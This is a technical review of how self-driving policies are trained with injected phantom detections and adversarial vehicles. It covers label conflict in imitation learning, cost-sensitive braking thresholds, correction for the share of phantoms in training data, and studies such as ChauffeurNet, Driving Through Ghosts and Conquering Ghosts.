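# Training Driving Policies against Phantom and Adversarial Obstacles

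## Driving policies, their training data and the two kinds of injected obstacle

A driving policy is the learned program in a self-driving car that turns what the car perceives into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers train it on examples of driving recorded on real roads or generated in a simulator. Nearly all of that driving is uneventful, so the policy can fail badly when something unusual happens. Researchers have therefore begun to add obstacles that rarely or never appear in ordinary driving to the training data.

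Some injected obstacles are phantoms, which appear in the policy's input but are not on the road. For example, perception software may mistake a reflection on wet tarmac for a stopped car and pass that car to the policy. Some papers call these obstacles "ghosts" or "false positives". Other injected obstacles are adversarial vehicles, road users that are physically present in a simulated scene and whose motion a researcher or an algorithm has chosen to make the policy fail. They can behave like a driver who swerves into a short gap on the motorway and then brakes. The policy should drive on when it encounters a phantom but get out of the way of an adversarial vehicle, so training on one can worsen its response to the other.

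### What goes in and what comes out

In *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator, a driving policy receives an observation oₜ at each discrete time step t. The observation contains readings such as camera images and speed, and the policy must return an action aₜ, which consists of three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. Many other policies, called planners, instead return a path as a series of waypoints, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. A conventional controller then works out the steering and acceleration needed to reach them.

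Planners differ more in their inputs. Some take no camera images. Instead, a separate perception system finds the other road users and gives the planner either a list of objects with positions and speeds or a top-down grid with the objects drawn in. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner of this kind built at Waymo, the self-driving company. Its input is a stack of top-down images, 400 by 400 pixels at 20 centimetres of ground per pixel. The images show the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, intended route, past positions of the ego vehicle (the car that the policy controls) and other road users, each drawn as a box. The planner outputs ten waypoints covering two seconds.

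A camera-fed planner uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested two well-known examples, UniAD and VAD, in *NeuroNCAP*. Both take images from all around the car, readings of the car's own motion and a command (left, right or straight), and return waypoints up to three seconds ahead. They still contain perception modules, but these modules pass on learned feature vectors, whereas an object-fed planner uses a list of objects that an engineer can read and edit.

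The policy's input format greatly affects how hard it is to inject obstacles. Adding a phantom to a top-down grid takes one more box, while adding one to camera images means painting the object into each view and keeping it consistent from frame to frame. Bansal and colleagues made a similar point about their synthetic data, which they could produce only because their planner worked on boxes.

### Copying a driver, learning from reward, and how small errors grow

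Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, usually a human driver. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning on pairs of observations oᵢ and expert actions aᵢ. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's action. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their imitation-learning policy on about 14 hours of driving.

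Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a reward at each step, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. In the CARLA experiments, the reward had five terms, which credited speed and distance covered towards the goal and penalised collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. Learning by trial and error is slow, and that policy trained for 10 million simulation steps, or roughly twelve days of non-stop driving, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues considered little for this method.

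Behavioural cloning is open-loop training, in which the next observation comes from a recording regardless of the policy's output. In closed-loop training, as on the road, the policy's actions change what it observes next. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* treats cloning as the dominant approach and the mismatch between open-loop training and closed-loop driving as its basic flaw. Once the policy drives itself, it reaches situations that the expert's recordings do not contain.

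*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound even when a policy copies an expert almost perfectly. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and drives for T steps. If mistakes stayed isolated, it would make about Tε of them. But a mistake can carry the car somewhere the expert never went, where the training data offer no guidance, and in the worst case the policy then errs at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T more, which gives a bound of T²ε. If the policy makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.01 when they are isolated to as much as 1 when they compound.

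This quadratic growth is a worst case, though it does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The policy drives, the expert labels the right action for each situation the policy got into, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from them quickly.

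Bansal and colleagues give an example of how the gap arises. A planner that receives its own past motion can learn to stop at stop signs by relying on the fact that the car in the recordings has already begun to slow. When the planner itself drives, nothing starts the slowing, so the car doesn't stop. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

DAgger needs an expert available during training, while closed-loop training needs a simulator. If the planner uses camera input, the simulator must render new images at every step. The survey highlights this computational burden and the gap between rendered and real scenes. Much of the appeal of injected obstacles is that editing the recordings takes less work.

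### What clean data leaves out

Clean training uses recorded or simulated driving with no injected obstacles, and this data contains few unusual or dangerous events. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters for construction zones, cut-ins, debris and similar events to select 6,888 miles from 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total distance. Many of the remaining scenes are more odd than dangerous, so the share of true near-crashes is presumably smaller. Collisions can be missing altogether, as in the 60 days of continuous driving used to train ChauffeurNet.

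*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, tests whether training on rare conflicts also helps a planner in ordinary traffic. In a highway simulator, they trained the same planner on either 834 scenes of ordinary traffic or 783 scenes built around a particular conflict, such as a cut-in or a braking car ahead. When tested on ordinary traffic, the planner had a crash rate (the share of test runs in which the ego vehicle hits something) of 19.8% after ordinary training and 8.9% after conflict training. It also drove less far after conflict training, 172 metres against 229, so some of the gain may come from caution. Caution can't explain all of it, because a second planner crashed about half as often after conflict training and drove further. Zhang and colleagues designed these conflicts by hand, whereas an adversarial vehicle adapts its motion to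 the policy's weaknesses. The extreme case is min-max training, where the policy trains for its best result against an adversary that tries to make that result as bad as possible.

Training data can also be too clean, because a planner trained on perfect object lists has no chance to learn that a detection may be false. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Through Ghosts*, point out that designers tune detectors to miss as little as possible, because a planner that relies on detections cannot avoid an object it never receives. This tuning also makes detectors report objects that do not exist. Jin, Han and Wang (2022), in *Conquering Ghosts*, trace false detections to disturbances such as fog, heavy rain, reflections and vehicle-like pictures, to inputs unlike the detector's training data, and to deliberate attacks.

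If the training data records the detector's raw output, two nearly identical inputs can be paired with opposite actions, because the human expert drove straight through the phantoms and stopped for the real cars. Supervised learning cannot fit both actions unless something else in the input distinguishes the phantoms from the real cars.

### The Tesla braking investigation

Cases of cars braking for nothing are well documented. On 16 February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022. In the opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), NHTSA estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars and reported that it had received 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers described cars that braked at highway speed without warning, sometimes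 repeatedly on one trip, while the driver-assistance system was on. Many called this phantom braking.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the case on 29 June 2026 with no action by the manufacturer. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists the 1,182 complaints the agency had received itself. A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in the lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The agency identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, though it added that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

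Early in the case, Jin and colleagues cited it as an instance of ghost vehicles and wrote of crashes resulting from such braking, but those crashes do not appear in the agency's file. The file records braking without a visible cause and does not establish what the software had detected. According to the file, some of the data fitted Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar plus cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to the updates. The danger Jin and colleagues had in mind, that a following car runs into the back of one braking for a ghost, remains plausible, although this case doesn't provide an example.

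### ChauffeurNet and the idea of synthesising the worst

The modern practice of training imitation-based driving policies on artificially created difficult situations owes much to ChauffeurNet. Bansal and colleagues found that pure imitation was not enough, even with 60 days of driving data and with other components handling perception and control. On a narrow street, the planner would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

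The researchers began their fix by altering recordings of real driving. They took a stretch of driving, shifted the ego vehicle's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned its heading by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point back to the original start and end. They discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept those that ran off the road or into other vehicles. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the planner would not learn a tendency to swerve.

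Bansal and colleagues next added a penalty for collisions. At each future moment, the planner predicts a map B of where the ego vehicle will be, and the training data supply a map Obj of where the other road users are. The penalty measures the overlap as the average of B × Obj over all pixels. On clean recordings it soon stops providing a training signal, because the expert never hits anything. The invented collisions provide one, but the imitation term still rewards copying the path that crashes, so Bansal and colleagues switched that term off at random for half of the examples.

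They tested each ingredient in closed loop, with 20 variations of each situation. After pure imitation, the planner hit a parked car about half the time, and the rate stayed at about half when they added perturbed examples and then a collision penalty. It fell to 10% when they also dropped the imitation term at random. Perturbed data alone did help the planner recover from a bad starting position. It recovered in half the cases with that data, compared with none after pure imitation and all of them with the full version. Behind a slow car, however, the full version tried to swing round and grazed the edge of the road in the two variations with the greatest difference in speed.

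Twenty runs per situation is a small test, but in these runs, adding bad situations to the data did little to help the planner with the parked car until the training objective also specified how to treat them. ChauffeurNet perturbed only the ego vehicle's own path and left the other road users unchanged. Phantom obstacles and adversarial vehicles extend this approach to everything else on the road.

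### The simulators and datasets

Five resources recur in the experiments. CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban streets with traffic, pedestrians, weather and rendered camera images. It is still in use in recent work, such as *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Li, Peng and colleagues built MetaDrive for reinforcement learning (*MetaDrive*, 2021). It sacrifices visual realism for speed, running at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC. It can generate roads and traffic or import recorded ones. The recordings can also be used for log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does.

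The Waymo Open Motion Dataset supplies much of the recorded traffic. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes its more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in six US cities, with maps and the track of every detected road user. The nuScenes dataset has only 1,000 scenes of the same length, but it includes the camera images, and most planners that take camera input train on it.

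NeuroNCAP turns nuScenes recordings into crash tests. It rebuilds the recorded street with a neural renderer and adds a vehicle that is stationary in the lane, oncoming or crossing. A collision follows in about four seconds unless the planner reacts. The planner scores 5 points for avoiding the collision, or up to 4 for hitting the vehicle at a lower speed than it would have without reacting. UniAD and VAD both failed badly, although their perception outputs for the scene were accurate.

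## The right response to a false obstacle and to a real one

When a phantom and a real car look the same to the driving policy, the training data pair one input with two opposite labels, driving on and braking. Training still produces a policy, but its output for that input is a compromise that depends on how the training objective measures error.

### What imitation makes of contradictory labels

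Some training examples share the same observation, an object ahead in the lane. In a fraction q of them, the object is a phantom and the expert doesn't brake, so the label is 0. In the other 1 − q, the object is real and the expert brakes at full force, so the label is 1. The policy receives the same input each time, so it must output a single braking level b for all of them.

If a fraction q of obstacles are phantoms, labelled 0 for no braking, and the rest are real, labelled 1 for full braking, then a policy that brakes with the same force b for both has an average squared error of q·b² + (1 − q)·(1 − b)². The derivative, 2qb − 2(1 − q)(1 − b), is zero at b = 1 − q, which is the average of the labels. If training minimises squared error, a policy trained with 30% phantoms therefore brakes at 70% of full force every time.

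That level of braking suits neither case. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, and half the examples are phantoms, so the network learns to brake at half force. Full braking would stop the car in 25 metres. At half force it needs 50, so it hits a real car standing 40 metres ahead at about 9 metres per second. If the object is a phantom, the car slows to the same 9 metres per second on an open road. Jin and colleagues trained their network with squared error on steering, accelerator and brake, so it would have this problem wherever the input didn't distinguish a phantom from a real obstacle.

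With absolute error, the loss is q·b + (1 − q)·(1 − b), which is linear in b with slope 2q − 1. The best choice is therefore full braking when q is below one half and no braking when it is above. This means the policy learns the median label. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general result that the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. The median is at least an action that an expert took, but a small change in the data, from 49% phantoms to 51%, switches the policy from an emergency stop to driving on. Bühler and colleagues used absolute error on waypoints.

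Some policies output a probability for each action instead of a braking level. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a policy trained in the usual way to match a better-informed expert's choices learns the expert's average behaviour given what the policy can observe. Here, such a policy would brake with probability 1 − q. If half the examples are phantoms and the policy samples a new action ten times a second, it switches between braking and not braking about five times a second.

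More data or a larger network can't remove the conflict. With squared error, the loss can't fall below q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half the examples are phantoms. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state more generally that if two situations look identical to the learner and the expert acts differently in them, the lowest achievable imitation loss is above zero.

A result from Jin and colleagues fits this account. They trained a simple imitation network on scenes with zero to two phantoms, without the component they had designed to detect phantoms. On scenes with three real vehicles and no phantoms, it scored 0.504 for agreement with the expert's controls, compared with 0.717 for their full network after clean training. It also braked more, averaging 0.163 compared with 0.128. The two networks differ in design as well as in training data, so the gap can't be attributed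 entirely to label conflict.

### An expert who knows too much

Researchers call the underlying problem an imitation gap, which arises when the expert acts on information the policy lacks. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The car should slow down, but the recordings contain no example of slowing for poor visibility because the expert could see far ahead. Phantoms create a similar gap because the human driver knows the road is empty and so never demonstrates what to do when unsure.

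One remedy is to make the expert act on what the policy can observe. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this in CARLA with a rule-based expert that had been reacting to road users outside the policy's view and relying on their exact speeds. The revised expert reacted only to visible road users, braked near hazards even without a predicted collision, and drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain. With the same architecture and amount of training data, the policy's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, where the score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. On a benchmark of short routes, it rose by only 1.4 points, from 83.6. The expert drove no better after the changes, so the improvement came from demonstrations that the policy could follow.

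In these experiments, the expert perceives objects that the policy does not, whereas a phantom is an object that only the policy perceives. The same reasoning should apply to phantoms, though the experiments don't test this.

A trainer can also keep the recordings and add a second training signal. Grislain and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning and found that this mitigated the failures. Their reward only subtracts a point for each time step spent in a collision or off the road. Weihs and colleagues vary the balance by situation, using imitation where the learner can reproduce the expert's choice and reward elsewhere. ChauffeurNet varies it more crudely, by removing the imitation term at random. In each case, someone still has to define a good response under uncertainty.

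### When braking is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the object is real, given everything the policy observes. In the example above, p = 1 − q. Let C_false be the cost of braking for a phantom and C_hit the cost of failing to brake for a real vehicle, with correct responses costing nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false and driving on has an expected cost of p·C_hit. Braking is the cheaper choice when

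p > C_false / (C_false + C_hit).

This is the standard threshold for decisions with unequal costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it for any choice between two classes. Suppose, for illustration, that a false stop costs 1 and a collision costs 9. The threshold is then 0.1, so the car should brake if there is more than a 10% chance that the object is real, even if it is probably a phantom. Only the ratio matters, so costs of 10 and 90 give the same threshold. The ratio can vary with the situation. With a lorry close behind, a false stop might cost 3 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 0.25.

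A policy trained with absolute error switches between braking and driving on at p = 0.5, as if the two mistakes were equally bad. When p, the probability that the obstacle is real, is between 0.1 and 0.5, the policy drives on where it should brake. Weighting errors on real vehicles nine times as heavily corrects this. If q is the share of phantoms among identical examples, the slope of the loss becomes q − 9(1 − q), and the policy keeps braking until phantoms make up 90% of those examples. With the same weighting, squared error still produces an average of the two responses, though one closer to full braking.

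Elkan recommends learning probabilities from the data as given and applying the costs afterwards, rather than building them into the training set, though his argument concerns Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. That advice suits a system that estimates the probability that each object is real as a separate step. A planner that goes straight from observation to waypoints never outputs that probability, so there is no value to compare with the threshold, and the costs have to enter through the loss or the reward.

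Published reward functions have often set these penalties badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares crashing halfway to the destination with staying parked. Of nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher. Even the most cautious of the nine would have scored driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the study's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

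### How the share of phantoms in training shifts the decision

Even with the right penalties, a policy can get p wrong if phantoms are much more common in training than on the road. In an illustrative case, the car detects an object from a reading that phantoms produce 20 times as often as real vehicles do. By Bayes' rule, this reading divides the odds that the object is real by 20.

If 2% of the objects reported on the road are phantoms, the odds start at 49 to 1 in favour of a real vehicle. Dividing by 20 leaves 2.45 to 1, a probability of 0.71 that the vehicle is real. That is far above the threshold of 0.1, so the car should brake.

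If the trainer makes half of the objects phantoms so that the policy sees plenty of them, the odds that an object is real start at 1 to 1. The evidence lowers them to 1 to 20, a probability of 0.048, so the policy drives on. It has learned its training data correctly, but on the road it hits a real vehicle in 71% of such cases if nothing else intervenes. With this evidence and these penalties, the policy starts driving on once phantoms exceed about 31% of training objects.

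Elkan proved the general formula for the correction, which in odds form is one multiplication. Going from 50% phantoms to 2% multiplies the odds of a real vehicle by 49, which turns odds of 0.05 back into 2.45. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use the same correction in medicine, where developers often train diagnostic models on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic sees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes two options, reweighting a trained model's predictions or retraining with a matching mix. A planner that outputs only a path has no probabilities to reweight. Its trainer can instead keep all the phantoms and restore their 2% weight in the loss by weighting each phantom at 0.04 and each real vehicle at 1.96.

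The correction assumes that only the share of phantoms changes and that each type of object looks the same in training as on the road. Crude artificial phantoms would break the second assumption, because the policy could learn to recognise the injection method. The correction also needs calibrated probabilities, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibrating first. If a network treats 20-to-1 evidence for a phantom as 1,000 to 1, the car drives on, because even with the correct 2% phantom share, the computed probability that the obstacle is real is only 0.047.

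### How strong the separating signal must be

Besides a realistic share of phantoms, training needs a signal in the input that separates them from real vehicles, such as the detector's confidence or the behaviour of surrounding traffic. Without such a signal, if 2% of objects are phantoms, every object is real with probability 0.98 and the right response is to brake every time, so the policy would learn nothing useful from the phantoms.

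The odds start at 49 to 1 that the object is real, and the cost rule justifies driving on only when they fall below 1 to 9. That signal must therefore favour "phantom" by more than 49 × 9 = 441 to 1. If 30% of the detector's reported objects were phantoms, the threshold would be 21 to 1. Ignoring phantoms is therefore easiest to justify where they are common, and a trainer whose detector rarely errs may do better to accept some false stops.

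Waiting can provide more evidence, since many phantoms vanish after a few frames, but it uses up braking distance when the obstacle is real. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was programmed to wait in this way. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so its software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The delay took up one of those seconds, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The late recognition and an operator who was looking at her phone also contributed to the failure, and the software would not brake hard if that would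 only reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash.

### The opposite risk: training only on attacks

Training with adversarial vehicles can cause the opposite error, making the policy expect too many attacks. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, and that such drift is five times as common before a dangerous cut-in as otherwise. If half the cars in training attack, the policy puts the probability of a cut-in at 0.83 and brakes. If only one car in a thousand on the road cuts in dangerously, the true probability is 0.005, and the policy should not brake even with the threshold at 0.1.

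Reinforcement learning can make this worse. When every training run contains an attack, braking early often avoids a large collision penalty, and there are no ordinary runs in which it only loses time. Unavoidable attacks add to the problem because they penalise the policy however well it drives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* discusses a related failure, in which a heavy collision penalty leads a policy that still drives poorly to stop moving. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

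A parked car doesn't crash, so crash rate alone won't reveal needless caution. Distance covered gives a better hint, as it did for the planner that Zhang and colleagues trained on conflicts. Keeping ordinary traffic in the training mix penalizes such caution, provided the reward also counts progress.

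## Adding phantom obstacles to the training data

In the basic method, an expert, usually a simulator's autopilot, drives through the true scene while engineers record the object list s and the expert's action a. They then add one or more phantoms g to a copy of the list and train the policy on the pair (s + g, a). The recorded action is still right because adding phantoms to the list doesn't change the true scene.

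Suppose the autopilot drove straight down an empty street. The engineers add a stationary phantom car to the recording, in the autopilot's path, and keep the original path as the label. Training now penalizes the policy for braking for this car, which training on clean data would never do. In other recordings, a real car stood in the same place and the autopilot stopped. The input therefore needs a cue that distinguishes the phantom from the real car, so that the labels don't contradict each other.

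One drive can supply many examples with different phantoms, and the engineers know which objects they added, so every phantom has a reliable label. The drawback is that they have to decide what a phantom looks like.

### How often, where, how fast and for how long

Bühler et al. and Jin et al. both used this method in CARLA. Bühler et al. added phantoms near the ego vehicle with a probability of 10%. Jin et al. added zero, one or two phantoms to scenes with three real vehicles, so a quarter of all objects were phantoms if the three cases were equally common. Neither team based its rate on detector measurements, and neither team's loss function corrects for an inflated share of phantoms.

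A phantom well clear of the ego vehicle's path adds little to training, because the right action is the same with or without it and a clean-trained policy would mostly ignore it anyway. In one of Bühler's tests, the policy completed 97.5% of its runs with its view limited to a radius of 18 metres, 57.5% at 12 metres and none at 6 metres. Average speeds were only about 4 metres per second, so phantoms more than 18 metres away would probably have made little difference. On a motorway, phantoms would matter at much longer distances.

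A phantom's speed can make it too easy to identify. If phantoms stood still in moving traffic, the policy could learn to ignore stationary objects and drive into a broken-down lorry. Jin and colleagues drew each phantom's initial speed and heading from a bell curve centred on the average for all vehicles at that moment, so a phantom viewed on its own looks like an ordinary car.

Persistence matters because many real phantoms flicker, and a policy with a memory could learn to discount an object that has only just appeared. Neither policy could have learned this. In Bühler's tests the phantoms typically lasted two to three frames, but the network takes one grid at a time and cannot compare it with the previous one. Jin's network receives the last eight time steps for each vehicle, but the phantoms come with a full history, as real vehicles do.

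### Using the detector's confidence as the cue

Detectors usually attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each object they report. Bühler and colleagues included this score in the policy's input, using a format they call Soft BEV (soft bird's-eye view). An ordinary top-down grid holds a 1 wherever there is an object and a 0 elsewhere. In the soft version, each occupied cell holds the confidence score instead, so a car with a score of 0.2 appears much fainter than one with a score of 0.9.

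The team had no real detector during training, so it generated the scores at random. It drew scores for real objects from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1) weighted towards high values, and scores for phantoms from a second curve weighted towards low values. The policy trained on 175,000 frames of an autopilot driving in one simulated town and was tested in another town with moderate traffic.

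The distance between the two curves limits what the policy can learn. Suppose phantom scores centre on 0.3 and real scores on 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. A score of 0.5 is then equally likely for a phantom and a real object, while a score of 0.3 is about 35 times as likely for a phantom. On a road where 2% of detections are phantoms, the earlier threshold of 441 to 1 means the car should ignore only objects that score below 0.16, which includes only about 15% of phantoms. If 30% of detections are phantoms, the threshold is 21 to 1, so the cut-off rises to 0.33 and the car can safely ignore about 57% of phantoms.

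In the tests, the clean-trained policy averaged 4.2 metres per second without phantoms and 3.2 with them. Its driving also became rougher, with average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) rising from 20.5 to 24.1. The phantom-trained policy averaged 4.2 metres per second with the same phantoms, and its jerk was 20.4. The team excluded speeds below 1 metre per second from these averages to avoid counting waits at traffic lights. This also excluded any time the clean-trained policy spent stopped in front of a phantom, so phantoms may have delayed it more than the averages show.

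The crash rate was 0% for the clean-trained policy, with or without phantoms, and 5% for the phantom-trained one. Learning to drive through some objects may have caused the crashes, but the test is too small to tell. Success rates in the same study differ by multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests about 40 runs per condition, so 5% would be two crashes. If two policies with the same crash rate drove 40 runs each and crashed twice in total, both crashes would belong to the same policy about half the time. Two crashes in 40 runs are also compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. Bühler and colleagues call the statistical significance of this measure low.

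The experiment also changed the grid and the training data together. The clean-trained policy received an ordinary grid, while the policy trained on phantoms received the soft grid. The team did not train a policy with only one of these changes, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the training data.

One of the controls suggests that much of the improvement came from the confidence score. When the team discarded detections below a confidence threshold before they reached the clean-trained policy, its speed under phantoms rose from 3.2 to 4.0 metres per second. This recovered four-fifths of the lost speed without retraining, although the crash rate was also 5%. However, using a threshold depends on knowing how the scores are distributed. When the team shifted the score distributions at random, the policy with the threshold slowed slightly to 3.9 metres per second, while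 the phantom-trained policy stayed at 4.2.

The phantom-trained policy's completion rate changed little as phantoms became more frequent. It completed 97.5% of runs when phantoms appeared with a probability of 5%, 92.5% at 10% and 95% at 50%. With 40 runs at each setting, the highest and lowest rates differ by only two runs, so the results don't show precisely whether completion declines with more phantoms.

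In the last test, the team replaced the made-up detections with those of a working detector that processed simulated LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. With a coarser sensor, the phantom-trained policy crashed in 5% of runs and the clean-trained one, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, crashed in 10%, which is again a difference of about two runs. With a finer sensor, both crashed in 5%. It's encouraging that a policy trained on invented confidence scores could use real ones. However, a detector can also report a phantom with high confidence, and then the policy can't use the score to recognize it.

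### Judging a vehicle by the traffic around it

Jin and colleagues wanted a cue that did not depend on the detector's confidence, so they used the behaviour of other traffic. When a real car brakes, the car behind it brakes too, but other drivers don't react to a phantom. A phantom may therefore look normal on its own but not fit the behaviour of the traffic around it.

Their network first summarises each vehicle's behaviour from its recent positions, speeds and headings and from a top-down map with its track marked in red. It then compares vehicles through a graph in which each vehicle is a node. The link between two vehicles d metres apart has the weight (10 − d)/10, so cars 2 metres apart have a link of 0.8, and cars more than 10 metres apart have no link. The network multiplies this weight by a learned attention score that reflects how much each neighbour matters. This produces a reliability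 vector for each vehicle, a short list of numbers that reflects how well the vehicle fits the scene. A second graph combines these vectors with the vehicles' motion, and the final layers output steering, accelerator and brake.

The 10-metre limit restricts where this can work. Cars at motorway speed normally keep much larger gaps, so the graph would have few links to compare.

Training had two stages. The team knew which vehicles were phantoms, so it first trained the reliability part to classify each vehicle as real or false. It then trained most of the network, including the reliability part, to copy the expert's controls. When the team instead froze the reliability part after the first stage, the network's controls matched the expert's less closely, especially in scenes with few real vehicles. The representation learned for classifying phantoms was evidently not the best one for driving.

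Jin and colleagues compared four models. Three used the full network, with one trained on clean data, one on scenes that always contained one phantom, and one on scenes with zero to two phantoms. The fourth, the plain imitation network without graphs, also trained on scenes with zero to two phantoms. The scores below measure how closely each model matched the expert's controls in scenes with three real vehicles.

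| Network | Phantoms in training | No phantom in test | One phantom | Two phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0.717 | 0.328 | 0.323 |
| Plain | Zero to two | 0.504 | 0.508 | 0.413 |
| Full | Always one | 0.516 | 0.513 | 0.531 |
| Full | Zero to two | 0.572 | 0.670 | 0.573 |

To compute the score, the team added up the absolute errors in steering, accelerator and brake for each test case. It then calculated the share of cases with a total error below 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and averaged the four shares. This measure is lenient. If the expert holds the accelerator at 0.5 and the policy instead releases it and brakes at full force, the total error is 1.5. That is below the loosest limit of 1.6, so an emergency stop on an open road still gets a quarter of the full score.

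A single phantom cut the clean-trained network's score by more than half. The network's average braking rose only from 0.128 to 0.141, and its average accelerator position fell from 0.448 to 0.390. These changes are too small to explain the drop. Much of the error must have been in the steering, or else the network pressed a pedal too hard in some cases and too lightly in others, so that the errors cancelled out in the averages.

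The plain network has the opposite pattern. Its score barely changed when a phantom appeared, but its average braking rose from 0.163 to 0.205, so a steady score does not guarantee steady behaviour. With one phantom present, the full network trained on zero to two phantoms scored twice as high as the clean-trained network, and its braking stayed almost the same, at 0.125 without the phantom and 0.122 with it.

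Phantom training made the network more robust but worse at ordinary driving. Without phantoms, the same network scored 0.717 after clean training and 0.572 after phantom training. A shortage of clean examples probably doesn't explain the drop, because the team collected 8,000 training samples for each number of phantoms. A network trained on all three sets would have seen as many clean samples as the clean-trained one.

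Phantom training raises the score by 0.342 when one phantom is present and lowers it by 0.145 when there is none. If a phantom is present for a fraction f of the driving, the average score improves only when 0.342f exceeds 0.145(1 − f), which means f must be above about 30%. Few working detectors can produce phantoms that often. This estimate is rough because it weights every point of the score equally, although a false emergency stop on a motorway is much worse than a slightly wrong accelerator position on an empty road. Even so, a loss of this size on driving without phantoms would be hard to accept without evidence that the car crashes less.

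Jin and colleagues do not provide that evidence, because their scores are open-loop comparisons with recorded controls. Oddly, the best network scored higher with one phantom than with none, and with 1,000 test samples per condition the gap is too large to be sampling error. Its training scenes contained one phantom on average, so training may have tuned it to that number. It also outscored the network trained only on scenes with one phantom, even when tested on such scenes. The variety in its training may explain this, but so may the amount of data, since it trained on three sets of samples and therefore three times as many examples.

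### Making the errors realistic, or as harmful as possible

Both teams invented their phantoms, but real detectors make mistakes in more regular ways. For example, a camera-based detector often reports the same car twice, at different depths along the line of sight. Unlike randomly placed phantoms, these duplicates always appear near a real vehicle.

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, trained a generative model to imitate such patterns. They ran three camera-based detectors on nuScenes recordings and gave the model the true scene, the map and the detector's output. The finished model takes a true scene and produces a list of detections that the detector might have reported, with errors such as missed objects, misplaced objects and phantoms. It matched the detectors' precision 15% to 32% more closely than the best of the simpler error models. Those models could not produce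 phantoms, and when the team removed that ability from its own model, the match became much worse.

The team used the model only for testing. It trained a planner on human driving paired with each detector's actual output, which is like injecting phantoms except that these came from the detector's own errors. It then searched the generative model for plausible errors that would make the planner collide. For one detector, the share of planned paths that hit something rose from 3.36% with typical errors to 6.20% with the worst ones, an increase of 85%. For the other two, it rose by 65% and 75%. So even a planner trained on a detector's real mistakes was vulnerable to unlucky combinations of them. These are open-loop figures over a three-second plan, and the 85% increase amounts to about three percentage points.

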